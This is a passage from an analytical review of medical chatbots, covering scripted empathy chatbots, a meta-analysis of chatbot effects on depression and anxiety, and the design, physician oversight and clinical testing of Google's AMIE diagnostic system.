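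The researchers left reflections unscripted because they consider them less risky than questions or advice. Reflections probably are less risky, but the generated Woebot's reply to a hungover user showed that they can still go wrong. Rephrasing questions is risky because, as MEDCOD's developers described, a small change in wording can change what a "no" means.

In the second experiment, 21 people used chatbots on their phones for ten days. Everyone used the rule-based chatbot for five days. For the other five, one group used the version with the full script and the other used the version guided by strategy. Compared with the rule-based chatbot, the full script raised empathy ratings by 0.70 standard deviations and the strategy version by 0.94. Over five days, motivation to exercise rose by 0.67 standard deviations with the full script, 0.75 with the strategy version and 0.20 with the rule-based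 chatbot.

No rating differed by more than 0.16 standard deviations between the two guided versions. Sun and colleagues call their performance comparable, but the sample is too small to establish that. With about ten people in each group, the margin of error on such a difference is roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a large difference. The saving in work is also uncertain, because the researchers counted utterances and did not measure the experts' time. Questions and advice may well take longer to write than the reflections the experts could leave out.

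### Effects on depression and anxiety

Ratings of empathy don't measure whether people get better. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies published between 2020 and 2025, nine of rule-based chatbots and six of language models. It reports effects in standard deviations, and a positive number means the chatbot did better than the control condition.

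| Symptoms | Type of chatbot | Studies | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | Rule-based | 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Depression | Language model | 3 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 |
| Anxiety | Rule-based | 8 | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Anxiety | Language model | 5 | 0.71 | −0.33 to 1.76 |

Only the effect of rule-based chatbots on depression is statistically significant. It is small, slightly below the 0.36 that Hang and colleagues found for CBT chatbots. The estimates for language models are larger, but their intervals are wide enough to include both harm and a very large benefit. In the direct comparison, language models did better by 0.10 for depression and 0.53 for anxiety, but neither difference is significant.

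More studies of the same kinds wouldn't necessarily settle the matter, because each group combines very different studies. The language models include Therabot, which treated people with diagnosed or likely disorders for weeks, but also ChatGPT explaining an operation to nervous patients. Three of the five anxiety studies compared the language model with nurses or doctors, which is a much harder test than comparing it with a waiting list. The rule-based chatbots reduced depression significantly more than no treatment. Their advantage over self-help reading was nearly as large (0.24), but far too uncertain to show whether they work better.

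Du and colleagues suggest combining rules with language models, but their analysis can't show whether such combinations work because it has no separate category for them. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to the same language model with or without a script and measure their symptoms some weeks later. The first experiment by Sun and colleagues compared a model with and without a script, but measured only people's impressions after a single session.

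## Consultation phases and physician sign-off in Google's AMIE

Google's researchers have also combined a language model with an outline of the consultation, and they have tried the system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), in a clinic. Its first version learned partly from recorded medical conversations. The version that patients in Boston used in 2025 runs on a general model without medical fine-tuning, and a program takes it through five phases.

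| Version | Language model | Structure | Tested with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First AMIE | Fine-tuned on medical conversations | Reasoning steps before each reply | 159 acted cases |
| AMIE with images | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Three phases | 105 acted cases |
| g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE") | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Three phases, a guard model and a physician's approval | 60 acted cases |
| Boston version | Gemini 2.5 Pro, later 2.5 Flash | Five phases | 100 patients |

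### From recorded visits to a general model

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the first AMIE on 89,027 transcripts of visits to American clinics, along with exam questions and summaries of medical records. The visits averaged about 150 turns, so they contained far more questioning than the short exchanges in MedDialog. But the transcripts were full of slang and interruptions and covered too few conditions.

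The researchers therefore had AMIE generate more conversations. One copy played the doctor, another played the patient, a third moderated, and a fourth criticised the doctor's performance. The doctor then tried again. The team discarded conversations that did not reach the right diagnosis and trained the next version on the rest. Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions.

Actors then played 159 patients in text chats with AMIE and with 20 primary care physicians. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. Doctors rarely take a history by typing, which probably widened the gap.

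When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the physicians' conversations with patients, it diagnosed the patients about as well as it had from its own conversations, and better than the physicians had. So AMIE was about as good as the physicians at asking questions and better at interpreting the answers.

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version of AMIE, which runs on a publicly available general model and adds the consultation phases. It can also ask for photographs of a rash, heart tracings or laboratory reports. In 105 cases played by actors, specialists rated it above physicians on 29 of 32 general measures. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes another branch of the project, in which AMIE follows patients over several visits and consults clinical guidelines and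 drug references. The paper compares this version with 21 physicians in 100 acted cases.

### A fixed order and a model's judgment

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the five phases of the Boston version. It talked only with adults, but a version for children might handle the feverish two-year-old like this:

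| Phase | AMIE's task | In the fever case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | Get basic details and the main complaint | A two-year-old has a fever and a cough |
| History taking | Ask about symptoms and medical background | "Is he drinking normally?" |
| Diagnostic validation | Ask questions that separate the likeliest conditions, then summarise and invite corrections | "Is he breathing faster than usual?" |
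| Assessment | Present possible diagnoses and next steps to discuss with a doctor | Probably a cold, but a doctor should rule out pneumonia |
| Wrap-up | Check understanding and answer questions | "What should I watch for tonight?" |

Throughout the conversation, the model updates a patient summary, a differential diagnosis, a list of missing information and a draft management plan. These form an explicit dialogue state that a person can read after every turn.

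The program fixes the order of the phases, but the language model determines what happens within each one and when it ends. The model writes the summary, lists the gaps, and chooses and words the questions. In Saab and colleagues' version, the program prompts Gemini to assess whether it has enough information for a reasonable differential diagnosis, and moves on if the answer is yes. AMIE could therefore leave the history-taking phase even if "fast breathing" is still on the list of gaps or was never listed.

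As in MIND, the psychiatric screening system, the model also receives the whole conversation, so its questions do not necessarily depend on this record. An investigator would still have much more evidence than a single-model chatbot's transcript provides.

### g-AMIE's guard model and structured note

In many places only licensed professionals may give a patient a diagnosis or a treatment plan. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, therefore separated the conversation from the advice. g-AMIE takes the history, and a physician later decides what to tell the patient. The physician doesn't have to be present during the chat, so the researchers call this asynchronous oversight. It works as follows:

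1. The model takes the history in three phases. It first asks broadly, then asks questions to test its list of possible diagnoses. Each of these phases ends when the model judges that it has enough information, or at a turn limit. In the last phase it summarises what it has learned, asks the patient to confirm this, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
2. A guard model checks every reply for individualized medical advice before the patient sees it. If it finds any, it revises the reply, up to three times.
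3. Another component writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and findings (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side, and can edit the note and the message. The physician then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

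The software enforces the note's layout through constrained decoding, which limits the model at each step to tokens that fit the required format. This does not ensure that the note's contents are true.

The model that talks to the patient is also instructed to give no advice. Vedadi and colleagues do not consider this instruction enough on its own, because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. The guard model's instructions define individualized advice in detail, with many examples. The team refined these instructions using older AMIE conversations that medical students had labelled.

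The limit of three revisions keeps the patient from waiting too long. Allowing more would help only with advice that the guard has detected, since any advice it misses reaches the patient unrevised.

### The test with 60 acted cases

Actors played each of 60 patients three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with a physician who had only a few years' experience. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against individualized advice, and wrote their own notes and draft messages. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and another group of physicians evaluated the results.

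| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave no individualized advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Definitely gave such advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Ranked the right diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The difference between 90.0% and 91.7% is one consultation. Only one evaluator judged each conversation, and the line between information and advice is hard to draw. When three people labelled older AMIE conversations for advice, their agreement was only 80%. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. In a clearer violation, a physician said they would order blood work during a consultation about epilepsy medication in pregnancy.

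Physicians normally give advice during a consultation and had no training for this unusual task, so their 71.7% compliance rate doesn't show that doctors can't follow such a rule. Comparing g-AMIE with what a clinic would need is more useful. If the evaluator was right about all six of its failures, its true compliance rate could be from about 80% to 96%. Even if only definite violations count, finding none in 60 consultations is compatible with a true violation rate of almost 5%. The experiment also didn't test g-AMIE without the guard, so its results can't separate the guard's effect on compliance from the instruction's.

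Examiners listed ten red-flag symptoms for each case. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, while the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. Vedadi and colleagues point out that even a very good clinician wouldn't ask about every symptom on such a list, so the remaining 35.8% is not a failure rate. But the average doesn't show whether g-AMIE left out the less relevant questions or the most important ones.

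### When a physician's edits make the diagnosis worse

The reviewing physicians edited g-AMIE's notes before approving them. The evaluators judged that these edits improved the diagnoses in four of 60 cases (6.7%), worsened them in 13 (21.7%) and left them about the same in 43. If edits were equally likely to help and to harm, an imbalance this large would occur about 5% of the time, so chance remains a possible explanation. Edits to the clinicians' notes improved the diagnoses more often, in 16.7% of cases for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 20.0% for the physicians.

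Some of the harm from reviewers' edits may be a matter of style. g-AMIE's notes were long, and reviewers often shortened them, for example by cutting the reasons for the differential diagnosis. Reviewers and evaluators may also have had different readers in mind, since doctors write notes for billing as well as for treatment. But g-AMIE's first diagnosis was right in about four out of five cases, so reviewers had less to correct and a greater risk of introducing errors.

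Reviewers made useful changes, often adding a recommendation for more urgent care or a missing test, and they consistently corrected invented or misremembered details. Such errors occurred in 12.5% of g-AMIE's cases, which was no worse than the clinicians' rate. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer would have to compare the note with the transcript to catch this error.

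Physician approval gives a clinic firm control over what it releases, because no diagnosis reaches the patient until a physician accepts it. These results give little reason to expect that approval also improves the average diagnosis. Its main value may be stopping rare, dangerous errors, which this experiment was too small to measure. If one draft in 200 told a patient with appendicitis to wait at home, a set of 60 cases would have about a 75% chance of containing no such draft.

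Physician sign-off is also less effective at catching omissions. If g-AMIE never asked about fast breathing, the reviewer would have to notice the omission and arrange a follow-up. In interviews, reviewers complained that the system gave them too few ways to contact the patient directly. Reviewing took them about 60% of the time that physicians in an earlier experiment had spent on a full text consultation. This saves considerable time, but if a clinic pressed reviewers to work even faster, they might read only the note.

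### The Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients had booked urgent appointments and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. At the end of the chat, AMIE tentatively suggested what their condition might be, as something to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

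A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen and had instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards the physician talked with the patient and corrected any mistakes.

In the March 2026 preprint, 100 patients had completed a chat, and the supervisors hadn't stopped any of the chats. This is compatible with a true rate of stopped chats of up to 3%. Halfway through, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster 2.5 Flash because replies were taking too long. The upper limit for each model is therefore nearly 6%, since each had only about 50 chats.

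The supervisors stepped in three times. In one case, they asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, they clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, they corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as a future one. The first two interventions filled the kind of gaps that a list of mandatory questions and an approved closing message are meant to prevent.

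The patients were also at lower risk than the general public. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. No patient needed to go to an emergency department, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would recognise one who did.

To measure accuracy, three physicians read each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and determined the final diagnosis.

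| Position on AMIE's list | Cases with the final diagnosis, out of 98 |
| --- | --- |
| First | 55 (56%) |
| Among the first three | 73 (75%) |
| Among the first seven | 88 (90%) |

These figures count a very close match as correct. They may also be somewhat too high, because the doctors could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnoses. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so some of the agreement may reflect AMIE's influence on the doctor. AMIE's accuracy was slightly higher in those cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant.

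Evaluators also compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with the doctors', without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patient and reading both the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without chatting with AMIE first, so it can't show whether AMIE made the visits shorter, safer or more accurate. Doctors returned 60 surveys. In 16 of them, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the material, and in 33 of the other 44, they said it had helped them prepare. Nobody had asked these doctors to approve AMIE's work, but a sign-off system in a busy clinic would have the same shortage of time.

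### From the preprint to The Lancet

*The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026, and Google announced it in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Press reports of this version give the number of patients as 98. The preprint's 100 includes two people who completed the chat but not the appointment, though the preprint left both out of its analysis. One was outside Massachusetts on the day of a video visit, which state law didn't allow, and the other had recovered. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) also reports that 114 patients enrolled.

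The main results appear unchanged, but the number of corrected or supplemented chats has risen from three in the preprint to "as many as six", according to Live Well News. That figure fits Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, which mentions one conversation with an invented statement and five in which clinical information was added. The conversations were the same, so the researchers presumably counted more kinds of remark the second time. Hits Radio also reports that a doctor rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility, which made the patient anxious.

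Some coverage made the accuracy sound better than it was. *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk* (Campbell, 2026) says that the AI got the diagnosis right 90% of the time, but that figure counts every case in which the correct diagnosis was on a list of up to seven. The AI's first suggestion was correct in 56% of cases. According to Hits Radio, the researchers write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs in the United Kingdom, told the station that the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without such close supervision.

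### What the phases contribute

Saab and colleagues concede that a sophisticated prompt might achieve much of what the phases do. They expected the phases to give them more control over the conversation and more reliable tracking of the diagnosis, and they report that their automated tests support this. In those tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote patient scenarios, conducted the consultations and scored them. Its scores for diagnostic accuracy are fairly trustworthy because it had the correct diagnosis when scoring. It is less reliable at detecting omissions, because a model that leaves out a question during a consultation may also miss the omission when scoring the transcript.

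The experiments with actors and patients provide little evidence about the phases' effect, because they tested AMIE as a whole. The first AMIE had no such phases and outscored physicians on 30 of 32 measures, while the version with three phases did so on 29 of 32. A system can therefore outscore physicians without the phases, but they may still be useful, since the cases, physicians and underlying models all differed. In Google's randomized study of visit preparation, a written workflow in the prompt already improved consultations, so a fair test of the phases would compare them with a prompt that sets out the same tasks in the same order.

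The rule for ending a phase should also be tested separately. In g-AMIE, the second phase can end once the model is highly confident in its diagnosis. When Brodeur and colleagues examined AMIE's differential diagnoses turn by turn in the Boston chats, they found that its confidence rose as the conversation went on but was not associated with accuracy. Confidence is therefore a poor reason to stop asking questions. Further questions improved the diagnoses in successful conversations but not in unsuccessful ones. This is partly true by definition, since a conversation counted as unsuccessful if it ended with the wrong diagnosis, but it also fits their comparison with doctors who settle on an answer too early.

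A clinic could replace the model's judgment at this point with a rule, like the one for learned policies, that keeps AMIE in the history-taking phase until the patient summary includes an answer to every essential question. Researchers could test the rule by running g-AMIE's 60 cases with and without it and counting how often each essential question goes unasked.
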